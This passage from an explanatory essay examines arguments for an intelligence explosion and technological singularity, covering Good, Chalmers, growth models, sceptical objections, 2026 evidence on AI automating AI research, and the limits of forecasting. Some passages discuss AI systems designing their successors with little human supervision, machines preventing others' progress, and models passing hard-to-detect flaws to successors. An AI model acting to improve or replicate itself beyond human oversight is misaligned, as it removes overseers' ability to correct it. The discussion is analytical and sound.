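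That margin depends heavily on population. Roodman does not work out the case in which births no longer respond to output, but his stability condition can be applied to it. With the same example values and population growing at a fixed rate, the threshold rises from −9 to about −1.6. The estimate of −3 then falls below the threshold, and the economy settles into steady growth. The exact thresholds depend on the example values, but the comparison explains how discoveries could become harder throughout history without preventing acceleration, and why that difficulty matters much more now that prosperity no longer brings larger families.

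*Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) uses the same change to explain why the world economy accelerated over ten thousand years, although income per person in the leading countries has grown steadily for the last 150. Rising output could increase population, capital and technology until richer societies began to have fewer children. If this explanation is right, a bigger economy alone will not bring the acceleration back. Extra output would have to produce extra researchers in some way other than through births, such as by building machines that can do research.

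## Could machines that design better machines cause a runaway?

They could, if each new machine speeds up design work by more than that work gets harder. Good assumed this condition in 1965 without stating it. Chalmers later made it explicit, and in 2026 economists tried to determine from data on AI development whether it holds.

### Good's argument, step by step

Good needed only a few sentences for the argument. Spelled out, it has three steps:

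1. A machine that surpasses every person in every intellectual activity can also design better machines than people can.
2. People designed this machine, so it can design one better than itself.
3. The same holds for each successor, so intelligence climbs far beyond the human level.

Good leaves out the second step, which Chalmers supplies in his 2010 paper *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*. By assumption, people were able to design the first machine, so if it can design something better than anything people could design, it can design something better than itself.

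The first step is open to doubt because Good's machine surpasses any one person, while thousands of people with different knowledge design AI systems together. Outdoing the best engineer at a company is easier than outdoing the whole company. The usual answer is that people can copy software, so one machine researcher can soon become many. In 1985, the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff discussed a rapidly growing population of artificial researchers. But copies need computers to run on, so hardware then becomes the limit.

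Each machine may be able to design a better one, but the last step of the argument doesn't establish how much better, or how long the work takes. Good wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) quotes this line as an example of a common confusion, the belief that fully automating AI research is enough to guarantee acceleration. Yudkowsky had earlier recast Good's argument as a question about the growth from "cognitive reinvestment", which means using intelligence to produce more intelligence.

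### Chalmers: from AI to AI+ to AI++

Chalmers defines three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, and AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He defines these terms in his paper, although the IEET, a transhumanist think tank, published a complaint in an article about one of his talks that he refused to define them.

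Chalmers's argument has three premises: there will be AI before long; if there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after; and if there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" within decades, so he claims much less than Vinge or Kurzweil did. Each premise carries the condition "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems.

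For the first premise, he argues that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to emulate it. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have it, should manage it faster. In 2010 he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction is not obviously extendible, and neither is brain emulation, since a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Machine learning, in which a system acquires its abilities from data, probably is extendible, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. The leading AI systems of 2026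 all come from machine learning, so this premise looks stronger now than when he wrote.

The third premise contains Good's explosion, which Chalmers traces to an assumption he calls the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Under this assumption, a machine 10% more intelligent than its designer can design one at least 10% more intelligent than itself, and a hundred 10% steps multiply intelligence nearly 14,000 times.

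If the thesis fails, an endless series of improvements may produce little total progress. In Chalmers's example, a 10% gain allows only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, halving each time. The compounded gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations follow. There is no explosion, even though every machine in the series is better than its designer, as Good said.

Chalmers thinks that gains are more likely to grow than to shrink. He writes that even among humans, small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results. His example is Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, while an average person invents nothing comparable. This is weak support because Turing built on other people's work, and the difference between inventing a computer and not inventing one doesn't show how much a slightly better designer could increase a machine's intelligence.

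He also admits that the argument depends on how intelligence is measured. The steps may stay the same size on one scale but shrink on another, such as a logarithmic scale. He therefore offers a version that does not rely on general intelligence. It requires one ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and another that people care about, such as scientific reasoning, which improves when the first improves far enough.

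Chalmers sorts the possible obstacles into three groups. Structural obstacles prevent self-amplification, correlation obstacles keep it from spreading to abilities that matter, and manifestation obstacles, which he calls "defeaters", leave the ability unused.

| Obstacle | How it would prevent an explosion | Chalmers's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Limit of intelligence (structural) | Humans are already close to the highest possible intelligence | It would be surprising if evolution had just reached a ceiling |
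| Failure of takeoff (structural) | Greater intelligence is possible, but people cannot create it | People can probably emulate brains and then improve on them |
| Diminishing returns (structural) | Each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one | Gains may well grow, and faster hardware would make up for some of the loss |
| Weak correlation | Machines improve at design but not at science or politics | Better designers could build other systems that have those abilities |
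| Disaster or shortage (defeater) | War, an accident or a lack of energy ends the work | Disaster is possible, but energy should last for many generations of machines |
| Disinclination (defeater) | People or machines decide not to create successors | One machine that wants a successor might be enough, if it comes first |
| Active prevention (defeater) | Governments or machines stop others from continuing | Prevention might not succeed indefinitely |

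David Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion, but he expects that if something does stop one, it will most likely be a lack of will or deliberate prevention. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the American government would not try it, because a foreign power might then be the first to build AI+ (AI more intelligent than humans).

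### A model in generations

A simple model puts numbers on the missing quantities. Suppose a team needs 12 months to design a machine that is 1.5 times as capable as the team itself. The machine then designs a successor that is again 1.5 times as capable, and so on. A more capable designer works faster in proportion, but each new design may also require more work. If each step is d times as hard as the one before, then

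months for generation n = 12 × (d/1.5)^(n−1)

If the work never gets harder, d is 1, and the generations take 12 months, 8 months, 5.3 months and so on. Even with infinitely many generations, the total is 12 × 3 = 36 months. If each step is 1.5 times as hard as the last, the designer's 1.5-fold gain in speed only offsets the added difficulty, and every generation takes 12 months.

| Each step is harder by a factor of | Second generation | Tenth generation | First ten generations | Endless generations |
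|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 8 months | 0.3 months | 35 months | 36 months |
| 1.2 | 9.6 months | 1.6 months | 54 months | 60 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years | no end date |
| 1.8 | 14.4 months | 62 months | 26 years | no end date |

The tenth machine is about 58 times as capable as the original team in every row, but the time it takes to get there depends only on the ratio of difficulty to capability. Growth is hyperbolic if the ratio is below 1, exponential if it is exactly 1, and slows down if it is above 1. Even without a runaway, a 58-fold gain in ten years would transform many industries.

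In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences uses a similar comparison in a more general model. Burtsev derives a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections, by comparing the strength of the feedback with the rate at which research gets harder. The effects of small improvements compound from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. According to Burtsev, a system can pass 1 before any acceleration becomes visible, and progress can be rapid for other reasons while the number is below 1. Rising difficulty can also end a runaway after it has started.

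An older version of the model covers only speed. In 1996 Yudkowsky supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of work, measured in the time the researchers experience. Once AI systems are the researchers, each doubling makes them think twice as fast, which halves the calendar time to the next doubling, so all the doublings together take four years. This assumes that each doubling requires the same amount of work, which corresponds to a d of 1, but the record of chip research contradicts that.

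Chalmers notes that the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion are logically independent. A machine could think a million times faster than a person without thinking any better, or think much better at the same speed. If both explosions happened together, each would speed up the other. He accepts that physical limits would stop the process short of infinity, but sees little reason to think that human thought is anywhere near those limits.

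### Objections from complexity, companies and bottlenecks

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that d is high. In "The Singularity Isn't Near", an article for *MIT Technology Review*, they described a "complexity brake". The more deeply scientists study a natural system such as the brain, the more specialised knowledge they need and the more complicated their theories become. They argued that faster computers alone would not help, because software as capable as a person would require scientists to understand thought, and that understanding comes slowly and irregularly.

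Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain can't be as complicated as Allen and Greaves supposed. The plan for it is in the human genome and compresses to about 50 million bytes. Most of the brain's apparent complexity must therefore come from repeating a limited number of patterns. But a short plan can be very hard to understand, and a brain also needs a body and years of experience before it can do research, so the size of the genome is a poor measure of how much work remains.

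Later events weakened both positions. Developers built the AI systems of the 2020s by training large networks on huge amounts of data, without first gaining the understanding of the brain that both sides thought necessary. Allen and Greaves were therefore wrong about what AI would require, but their more general claim, that each advance makes the next one harder, has much better support. Bloom and co-authors found this pattern in one field after another.

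Ramez Naam, a computer scientist and novelist, argues that some companies are already self-improving superintelligences. The chip maker Intel, for example, uses tens of thousands of people and an enormous number of processors to design better processors. This is the kind of feedback loop Good described, but it produced decades of steady exponential growth instead of an explosion. Naam adds that creating a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard, which would mean a ratio above 1 in the generation model.

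The chip data give a rough idea of that ratio. Bloom and co-authors reported an 18-fold rise in the number of chip researchers. Chip density doubled about twenty times over the same period, so each doubling took roughly 15% more researchers than the one before. These researchers were already using faster computers, so better chips did help them design the next ones, but not enough to offset the growing difficulty.

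Defenders of the intelligence explosion can answer that Intel's engineers did not improve. Better chips sped up their simulations but left their thinking, meetings and training at human speed. In Good's loop, the machine being improved is also the designer, so each improvement affects all the thinking that goes into the next design. Intel's history is therefore weak evidence about a loop with no people in it, but much better evidence about the mixed teams of people and machines that do AI research today.

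In 2008 J. Storrs Hall, who has worked on both AI and nanotechnology, called many stories of an overnight takeoff circular, because they give the machine superhuman abilities at the start and then use those abilities to explain how it became superhuman. To improve everything about itself, from software to chip factories, a new AI would have to outdo the entire world economy. Hall thought it would do better to specialise in what it did best and buy the rest, as a person or company does.

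Hall's objection is strong against stories about one isolated machine in a laboratory. It is weaker against Good, who openly assumes a machine better than any person at every intellectual task and derives the explosion from that. His assumption may be false, but his reasoning is not circular. If Hall is right, though, AI would improve itself as part of a wider economy, and how fast it improved would depend on the suppliers of everything it had to buy.

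Computing power is the most important of those purchases. AI researchers test ideas by training models, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Cleverer researchers may choose better experiments, but each experiment still needs chips and time. One attempt to estimate how far extra researchers can replace experiments was inconclusive.

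Even a small delay of this kind changes the outcome of the generation model. Suppose that 3 of the first 12 months go to a training run that greater intelligence cannot shorten, while the other 9 months shrink as before. Each generation then takes at least 3 months, so the model no longer predicts infinite capability at a finite date. Growth is still extremely fast, settling at four generations a year, or a fivefold increase in capability every year. With a training run of one month, it would be faster still.

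Bottlenecks can also arise inside the software. Suppose an AI system runs two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and machines can improve only one of them. Even if they reduce the computing power that process needs to zero, the system becomes only twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to cause growth spurts, in which AI development accelerates and then stalls until machines can also improve the other part. They think this is especially likely because AI systems do best on tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster.

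Their paper also makes Chalmers's correlation obstacle more precise. AI systems could keep getting better at improving algorithms without getting much better at the broader tasks that matter to the economy. The inner loop might then accelerate with little visible effect on the outside world, particularly if the broader abilities depend on data that is hard to collect.

Thorstad (2022) draws the strongest conclusion from objections of this kind, arguing in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis rests on "scientifically implausible growth assumptions" and that Chalmers has not overcome the case for scepticism. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, agree that ideas get harder to find but reach a different result because they count two kinds of feedback: progress in one field of research helps others, and higher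 output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth infinite within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this if automation spreads quickly enough.

The two sides disagree mainly about what full automation would change. Thorstad can cite a long record of diminishing returns to research, but people did that research. Davidson and colleagues have to assume how strong the feedback will be once machines do it. No historical data can confirm their assumption, though data on AI systems that already do part of the work can come closer to confirming it.

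### How far had the loop closed by late 2026?

Much of the argument about recent progress comes from different uses of the term "recursive self-improvement". METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, reports that some people use it whenever AI helps to improve AI. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI that improves itself without people. AI development clearly met the first definition by 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the last definition and said in June that its systems did not yet meet it.

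In June 2026, Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software, and that engineers were delivering about eight times as much code as before 2025. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), a prospectus for selling shares to the public, on 26 October and amended it a week later. According to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026), the amended version gives Claude's share for September as more than 90%, and the daily amount of code per engineer from July to September as more than 45 times the 2024 average.

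These figures measure the amount of code, which is a poor guide to progress. If both multiples count the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold within months, and nothing suggests that AI research sped up as much. People's estimates of their gains are far lower. In a METR survey, technical workers reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic put the figure for its own staff at about 4 when it released the model Claude Mythos Preview. Self-reports are also unreliable, and a company that sells AI has an interest in reporting high numbers.

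Anthropic has tried to measure research more directly with an index, published in September 2026, of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic's own models made the ratings, so the index is partly an AI system's assessment of AI work. The company also looked for a sustained doubling in the pace of its progress but found none. Machines can evidently take over a quarter of the work without doubling its speed, as the bottleneck objection predicts.

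OpenAI announced in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that completes well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people decide what to investigate. Help Net Security, a trade publication, reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human intervention. Such a system does only part of a designer's job, and Good's argument requires a machine that does all of it.

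Cunningham and colleagues used published data to estimate whether the loop sustains itself. They measure capability by an index that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many tests, and algorithmic efficiency by how little computing power a given level of capability requires. The loop then has three links:

- A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the capability index.
- Each extra point makes AI research more productive by some percentage.
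- A 1% increase in research effort eventually brings about 1% more efficiency.

To reproduce the original 1% gain, each point on the index must make research at least 15% more productive, since 0.065 × 15 is about 1. The calculation follows the gain around the whole loop, so the result does not depend on the index's scale. This removes Chalmers's problem of how to measure intelligence.

The economists estimate that the actual effect since the arrival of coding agents, which write and edit software on their own, is about 9% per point. A 1% gain therefore leads to a further gain of about 0.6%, then 0.34%, and so on. Over many rounds, the feedback turns the initial 1% into about 2.4%. That is a large boost, but each round adds less than the one before, as in Chalmers's series of 10%, 5% and 2.5%.

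The estimate is too rough to settle the question. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, in line with one well-known study. The paper also lists a newer estimate of a tenfold increase, which would lower the threshold in the same formula from 15% to about 7%, below the measured 9%. But if total research effort is growing faster than the paper assumes, each unit of effort achieves less and the threshold rises. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of research computing power it devotes to internal coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. The paper adds that the effect per point has been increasing, and METR's note on the paper says its authors "cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration".

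Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, sees at least a 60% chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. In *Import AI 455*, Clark (2026) writes that in 2022 AI systems could handle tasks that would take a person about 30 seconds, and that in 2026 they could handle tasks that would take about 12 hours. He argues that much of AI research breaks down into tasks of a few hours. The step from tasks to research is the weak point in this argument, because somebody also has to choose the tasks, notice when a result is wrong and decide when to abandon an approach. OpenAI still leaves those parts of the work to people.

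The amended prospectus goes further than anything Anthropic had said before the autumn. Infobae reports that the company wrote that it could "imminently" reach what its safety policy calls dramatically accelerated progress due to AI. Anthropic based this statement on internal estimates and expectations about future models, and explicitly excluded current ones. Legal penalties for misleading investors discourage companies from inventing claims in a prospectus, but companies also list every conceivable risk to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a forecast of rapid progress helps to sell shares.

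Chalmers thought a lack of will was the most likely thing to stop an intelligence explosion, and Anthropic's IPO filing contains evidence on both sides. Anthropic does not expect that it could safely let Claude design and build successive models without meaningful human supervision, even if that becomes technically possible. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* gives one reason: a model could pass its flaws on to its successors, where they would be hard to detect. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz interprets having AI build its own successors as the core of the company's business plan, because Anthropic tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't do this.

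## Why would accelerating progress make the future unpredictable?

Faster progress alone shortens the period that people can foresee, but it does not end foresight at a particular date. The stronger claim, that nobody can know what lies past a certain point, depends on greater-than-human minds arriving. Writers on the singularity often move from one claim to the other because they use at least five different arguments for an unpredictable future, some of which would hold even if progress were slow.

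### A mind smarter than the forecaster

In the 1993 paper, Vinge returned to the trouble science fiction writers had with the distant future. He wrote that they increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future", and that even an empire of a few planets now seemed to belong to a time after human beings.

The authors' difficulty is weak evidence. A novel needs characters that readers can understand, so a world run by very different minds may be hard to write about even if someone could forecast its main features. A more formal version of the argument comes from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, gives a proof by contradiction:

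1. Suppose a person could accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. The person would therefore be as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

This proves less than the paper's title suggests. By unpredictability, Yampolskiy means that people cannot "precisely and consistently predict what specific actions" a system will take, even if they know its goals. He accepts that they can do better than chance. Someone could predict 95% of a machine's decisions without contradicting the proof, because the other 5% might include every decision in which the machine was better than a person. The makers of the chess computer Deep Blue did not know its moves in advance, but they could predict that it would play to win.

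The second step also assumes that the person predicts by thought alone. Anyone with a copy of the machine could run it on the same inputs and see what it decides, without becoming more intelligent. A defender of the argument can reply that the person and the copy together are as intelligent as the machine. But running a copy works only if it receives exactly the same inputs as the original, which is easy for a chess position and almost impossible for events in the outside world.

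Yampolskiy also mentions Rice's theorem, which states that no general method can decide, for every possible computer program, whether the program will behave in some particular way. But the theorem covers ordinary programs as well as intelligent ones, and engineers can still prove facts about individual programs. It is therefore not evidence that the arrival of superintelligence would change what people can predict.

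Vinge distinguishes between weak and strong superhumanity, and each would make prediction fail for a different reason. A weakly superhuman mind, running at a million times human speed, would do about 2,700 years of thinking in a day. People might be able to work out each of its decisions, but far too slowly to predict them. They could still study and understand the machine's actions afterwards.

In a debate on the Extropians email list (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998), Vinge put uploads in this class. An upload is a copy of a human mind running on a computer. He wrote that speeding up the copies would not make them "much greater within themselves", although outsiders would see a form of superhumanity.

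Extra time would not help a forecaster predict what a strongly superhuman mind would do. People may be as far below such a mind as Vinge's dog is below them, but unlike dogs, they can write down a long chain of reasoning, check it piece by piece and use machines to follow it. Vinge admitted that it was hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, so nobody can yet test whether it would always be beyond human understanding.

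He also compared people with simpler animals, telling the magazine Reason that events beyond the singularity are as unimaginable to people "as opera is to a flatworm". Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the 1998 debate, doubted such comparisons. He argued that insects don't understand people, but their instincts contain a rough model of human behavior that often works. Butterflies fly away from large animals, including humans, and lice and cockroaches thrive in human company.

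Even if the argument is sound, it does not imply that prediction would suddenly fail when machines overtake people. Yampolskiy proposes as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the forecaster and the mind being predicted. By that rule, a machine slightly cleverer than the cleverest human would be only slightly more surprising, and the future would become harder to predict as the gap widened. People already face some unpredictability of this kind. Most cannot predict a grandmaster's moves, and Yampolskiy notes that even a program less capable than a person may surprise its makers if it searches among options that people find hard to handle.

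In 1995 Vinge called things beyond the singularity completely unknowable, but in the 1998 debate he claimed only that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". He then ranked several scenarios by likelihood, joking that he had no business speculating about them. Hanson concluded that Vinge seemed to mean little more by the singularity than that big changes would come with superhuman minds.

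### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can predict the course of human history. His target was historicism, the belief that history follows laws towards a definite end, as in Marxism. He used two premises:

- The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
- No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.

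Popper defended the second premise by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet. If anyone in 1957 had clearly understood how it would work, that understanding would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper conceded that this short argument was not a strict proof. His longer argument, published in *The Open Universe* in 1982, was intended to show that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results.

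If Popper's proof is correct, no mind that is still learning can foresee its own discoveries, however intelligent it is. A superintelligence might still foresee what human scientists were about to discover, because it could have discovered the same things already.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the second premise is true only by definition. Popper counts as future knowledge only what nobody knows today, so it follows that nobody knows it today. The article compares this to a professor who tells students that they will get some exam questions wrong because they cannot know answers that they don't know. The reason is true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, logic alone cannot show that important discoveries lie ahead. This criticism of the proof is fair, but it does little to weaken the practical conclusion, since the article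 itself accepts that unexpected knowledge will probably continue to shape history.

A bigger problem for Popper is that people can have partial knowledge of a discovery before it is made. Some people in the early twentieth century predicted television, although they did not know how to build a set. Forecasters who used Moore's law likewise predicted the density of future chips without knowing how engineers would achieve it. Popper's argument rules out knowing the content of a discovery in advance, but people may still know roughly what a future device will do, or how well it will do it. The argument therefore applies to Kurzweil's forecasts of what people will learn and build with computing power, but not to his forecasts of its price.

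Another of Popper's objections, that trends are not scientific laws, does apply to the price curves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a law describes what happens whenever certain conditions hold, whereas a trend describes only what has happened so far and can stop or reverse when the conditions behind it change. By this standard, Kurzweil's "law of accelerating returns" is a trend. Popper argued that astronomers can predict eclipses far ahead only because the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, and that modern society is none of these.

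Popper ruled out only unconditional forecasts of events that depend on new knowledge. He thought an economist could still test a theory by predicting that certain developments would follow under certain conditions.

Both premises of Popper's argument were as true in 1600 as they are today, and they would remain true if science slowed down, so the argument does not imply any date at which the future becomes unpredictable. Acceleration matters only because it brings more unforeseen discoveries each year, which makes forecasts go out of date sooner.

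### Less time to look ahead

The argument from speed assumes that foresight covers a certain amount of change, not a certain number of years. If change gets faster, the same foresight covers a shorter time. Suppose a forecaster can see as far as three doublings of some technical ability, which is an eightfold increase. If D is the doubling time, then

reach of the forecast = 3 × D

If forecasters can predict three doublings ahead, they can forecast six years ahead when the doubling time is two years, 21 months when it is seven months, and 12 months when it is four months. Planning gets harder as the doubling time shortens, particularly for a law or a power station that takes several years to prepare. But the forecast range shrinks only in proportion to the doubling time, so it stays above zero as long as the doubling time does.

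Hyperbolic growth makes the effect stronger. If each doubling takes half as long as the one before, three doublings always take up seven-eighths of the time left before the equation becomes infinite. A forecaster who can see three doublings ahead therefore sees seven years ahead when eight years are left, and seven months ahead when eight months are left. The forecast never extends past the date when the equation becomes infinite, but the equation stops applying there anyway.

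Vinge expected that developments people had thought might take "a million years" would probably happen in the next century. Nobody could ever describe life a million years from now, and on this view, faster progress would bring equally unpredictable changes within a lifetime.

The assumption of a fixed number of doublings is questionable, because how far ahead people can forecast depends on how regular a process is as well as how fast it runs. The growth of bacteria that double every twenty minutes is easy to forecast for several hours if they have enough food. Chip density doubled about twenty times, close to schedule, so forecasts of density stayed accurate for many more than three doublings. Forecasts of how people would use the chips stayed accurate for a much shorter time.

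Fast progress in laboratories may also change ordinary life only slowly. Finney suggested in the 1998 debate that new ideas might appear far faster than society could absorb them, so that some people would push ahead while others hung back. Hanson replied that economic growth had long worked this way, since there had always been more ideas than people could put into practice, and their capacity to absorb change had limited the pace. If Hanson is right, people may be able to predict daily life further ahead than the state of research.

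Hanson also doubted that faster-thinking machines would speed up progress as much as Vinge expected. Vinge had argued that animals adapt mostly through natural selection, while people solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out possibilities in their heads. He expected computers that ran such simulations much faster to bring another change of the same size. Hanson answered that progress had sped up greatly over the past hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, although human brains ran no faster, and that much faster computers had hardly raised the rate of progress since. Finney replied that computers had still contributed too little of the world's total thinking to have a visible effect.

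### Small errors that grow

A system is chaotic if tiny differences in its starting state grow exponentially. Let λ (lambda) be the rate at which an error grows. After a time t, an initial error has multiplied by e^(λt), where e is the mathematical constant 2.718. A forecast becomes useless when its error reaches the largest size that the user can tolerate. Solving for that moment gives

horizon = (1/λ) × ln(tolerance/initial error)

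Better measurement extends the prediction horizon surprisingly little, because the horizon depends on the logarithm of the initial error. Reducing that error to a thousandth of its size adds ln(1000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to the horizon, and another thousandfold reduction adds the same amount.

Heninger (2023) gives the example of a pinball machine in which a ball bounces between round disks. The uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with every bounce, so λ is ln 5, or 1.6 per bounce. An uncertainty the size of an atom becomes as large as the disks after 12 bounces. By the formula above, measuring the position a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only about four bounces.

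This limit applies to people and superintelligences alike, at any pace of technical progress. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* points out that quantum physics guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms, and that chaotic motion can magnify it to visible size surprisingly quickly. A reply titled *chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts such limits, including one of about two weeks for weather forecasts, but argues that they would not stop a superintelligence from outsmarting humanity, since it would only have to predict better than its opponents to win a contest.

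Whether history is chaotic is a harder question, and scholars debated it at length in the 1990s. *Exorcising Laplace's Demon* defends a chaotic model of history. *Scientism without Tears* (1995) gives reasons to regard history as nonlinear, meaning that effects need not be proportional to their causes. It replies to Roth and Ryckman, who had criticised the use of such concepts in historical explanation. It also examines whether the complexity is local, affecting some places and periods more than others. If so, a small accident might have far larger effects at a turning point than in a quiet decade.

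In *History lessons*, the psychologist Trevor Harley considers the possibility that some outcomes are robust, meaning that history would reach them from many different starting points. His main example is the origin of the First World War. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo set off the crisis of 1914. If the rival alliances would have gone to war over some later crisis anyway, small events affected only when the war began, but we can't test this because we can't rerun history.

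One way chaos could affect history is through individual decisions. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) suggests that even an arbitrarily intelligent system could not predict some things about human brains. If a tiny disturbance in a ruler's brain can change the decision to start a war, the consequences of that decision are unpredictable too. Processes that combine millions of decisions, such as the demand for bread, are probably much steadier.

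The formula cannot be used to date any of this, because nobody has equations for society from which to calculate λ, or an agreed way to measure the error in a description of today's world. Chaos could still provide one possible basis for the speed argument. Suppose that errors in forecasts about society grew fivefold with each doubling of technology, as they do with each bounce in pinball. An initial error of 1% would then reach 100% after slightly less than three doublings, however many months those took. Forecasts would have the fixed reach that the speed argument assumes, but no evidence yet shows that errors grow in this way.

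### Models built for human beings

Every forecast about society relies on a model of how people behave, even if only a rule of thumb, and the evidence for that model comes from past behaviour. If new kinds of actors take over, or if people change enough, that evidence no longer supports the forecast. This is one way to read Vinge's remark that old models must be discarded at the singularity, and it applies even if people can understand the new actors.

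Labour markets are a simple example. A new worker takes roughly twenty years to raise and educate, so economists can estimate the size of a future workforce from the number of children alive today. If a company could copy a machine worker in minutes, that estimate would be useless, even if each machine were no more intelligent than an average person.

Vinge thought that strongly superhuman minds could copy and merge parts of themselves, and communicate far faster than people can by speech or writing. He concluded that ordinary ideas of good and evil would no longer fit, because they assume "isolated, immutable minds". Elections, contracts and criminal law also assume that one can count people and recognise the same person later. Forecasts about those institutions would become meaningless if people could split and merge.

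A model can also fail because of changes more ordinary than superhuman intelligence. Von Foerster's population equation, for example, failed after families began to have fewer children.

Even if old models failed, researchers could observe the new actors and build new models of them. Engineers can rerun a program under controlled conditions far more easily than they can repeat a human life. The old models also would not all fail together. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 debate, imagined human beings dissolving into "an inhuman soup of thinking abilities" while an economist observed only a modest rise in national output. The economist's growth model would still work in that world, even though a novelist would no longer understand it at all.

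How much warning people get depends on how quickly machines replace them as decision-makers. If machines took over decisions in one industry after another across several decades, forecasters could correct their models as they went. If it happened within weeks, they would need new models before they had any data to build them from.

### Where a sharp horizon could come from

| Argument | Needs superintelligence? | Needs acceleration? | Gives a sharp horizon? |
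|---|---|---|---|
| Smarter mind | Yes | No | Only for perfect prediction of every choice; other predictions get worse as the gap widens |
| Future knowledge | No | No | No, it holds in every age |
| Speed | No | Yes | No, the reach shrinks in proportion to the doubling time |
| Sensitivity | No | No | It limits detailed forecasts, but the limit moves forward with the present |
| Broken models | No, a large change in human behaviour is enough | No | Only if the actors change suddenly |

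Only the argument from speed requires acceleration, and it doesn't establish a point beyond which the future can't be predicted. Such a point could also arise without acceleration, because machines could overtake people at a steady pace, as in Sandberg's model. Acceleration matters most when combined with the arrival of superhuman minds. If the gap between machines and people widened over a century, each generation would have time to get used to slightly less comprehensible machines. If an intelligence explosion opened the same gap in a few months, the gradual loss of foresight would seem sudden to anyone living through it.

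How far ahead people can predict also depends on their intelligence. Michael Lorrey argued in the 1998 debate that the singularity is a horizon nobody ever reaches. As technology makes people more intelligent, they come to understand what once seemed incomprehensible, and a new horizon forms further ahead. People who keep their old abilities would not see as far, and Lorrey expected future societies to contain groups that could no longer understand one another.

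Vinge agreed that a person who became greater than human would more properly see the singularity as a horizon, but he preferred the word "singularity" for two reasons. People had been flexible enough to cope with past technological change, but he expected the coming change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee and a human. "Horizon" also suggests that the same person arrives on the other side. Vinge compared the change to an embryo of a few cells growing into a child. One could call the child an enhanced embryo, but he thought the difference was too large for that description to fit.

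## What could still be foreseen about a world after the singularity?

People could probably foresee some of the limits on a world after the singularity and some of what its most powerful inhabitants would do, but little about what living in it would be like. Several of Vinge's critics made similar arguments in 1998, when Robin Hanson asked them to examine the claim that nobody can know what comes after greater-than-human minds.

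### The 1998 exchange

Hanson (1998) explains in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it, so he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's version alone. Thirteen commented, including Hanson himself, Yudkowsky, Sandberg, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Max More, the physicist Michael Nielsen and the science fiction writer Gregory Benford. Good and the roboticist Hans Moravec were invited but did not comment. Vinge replied to the comments, and an open email discussion ran from 6 to 20 September.

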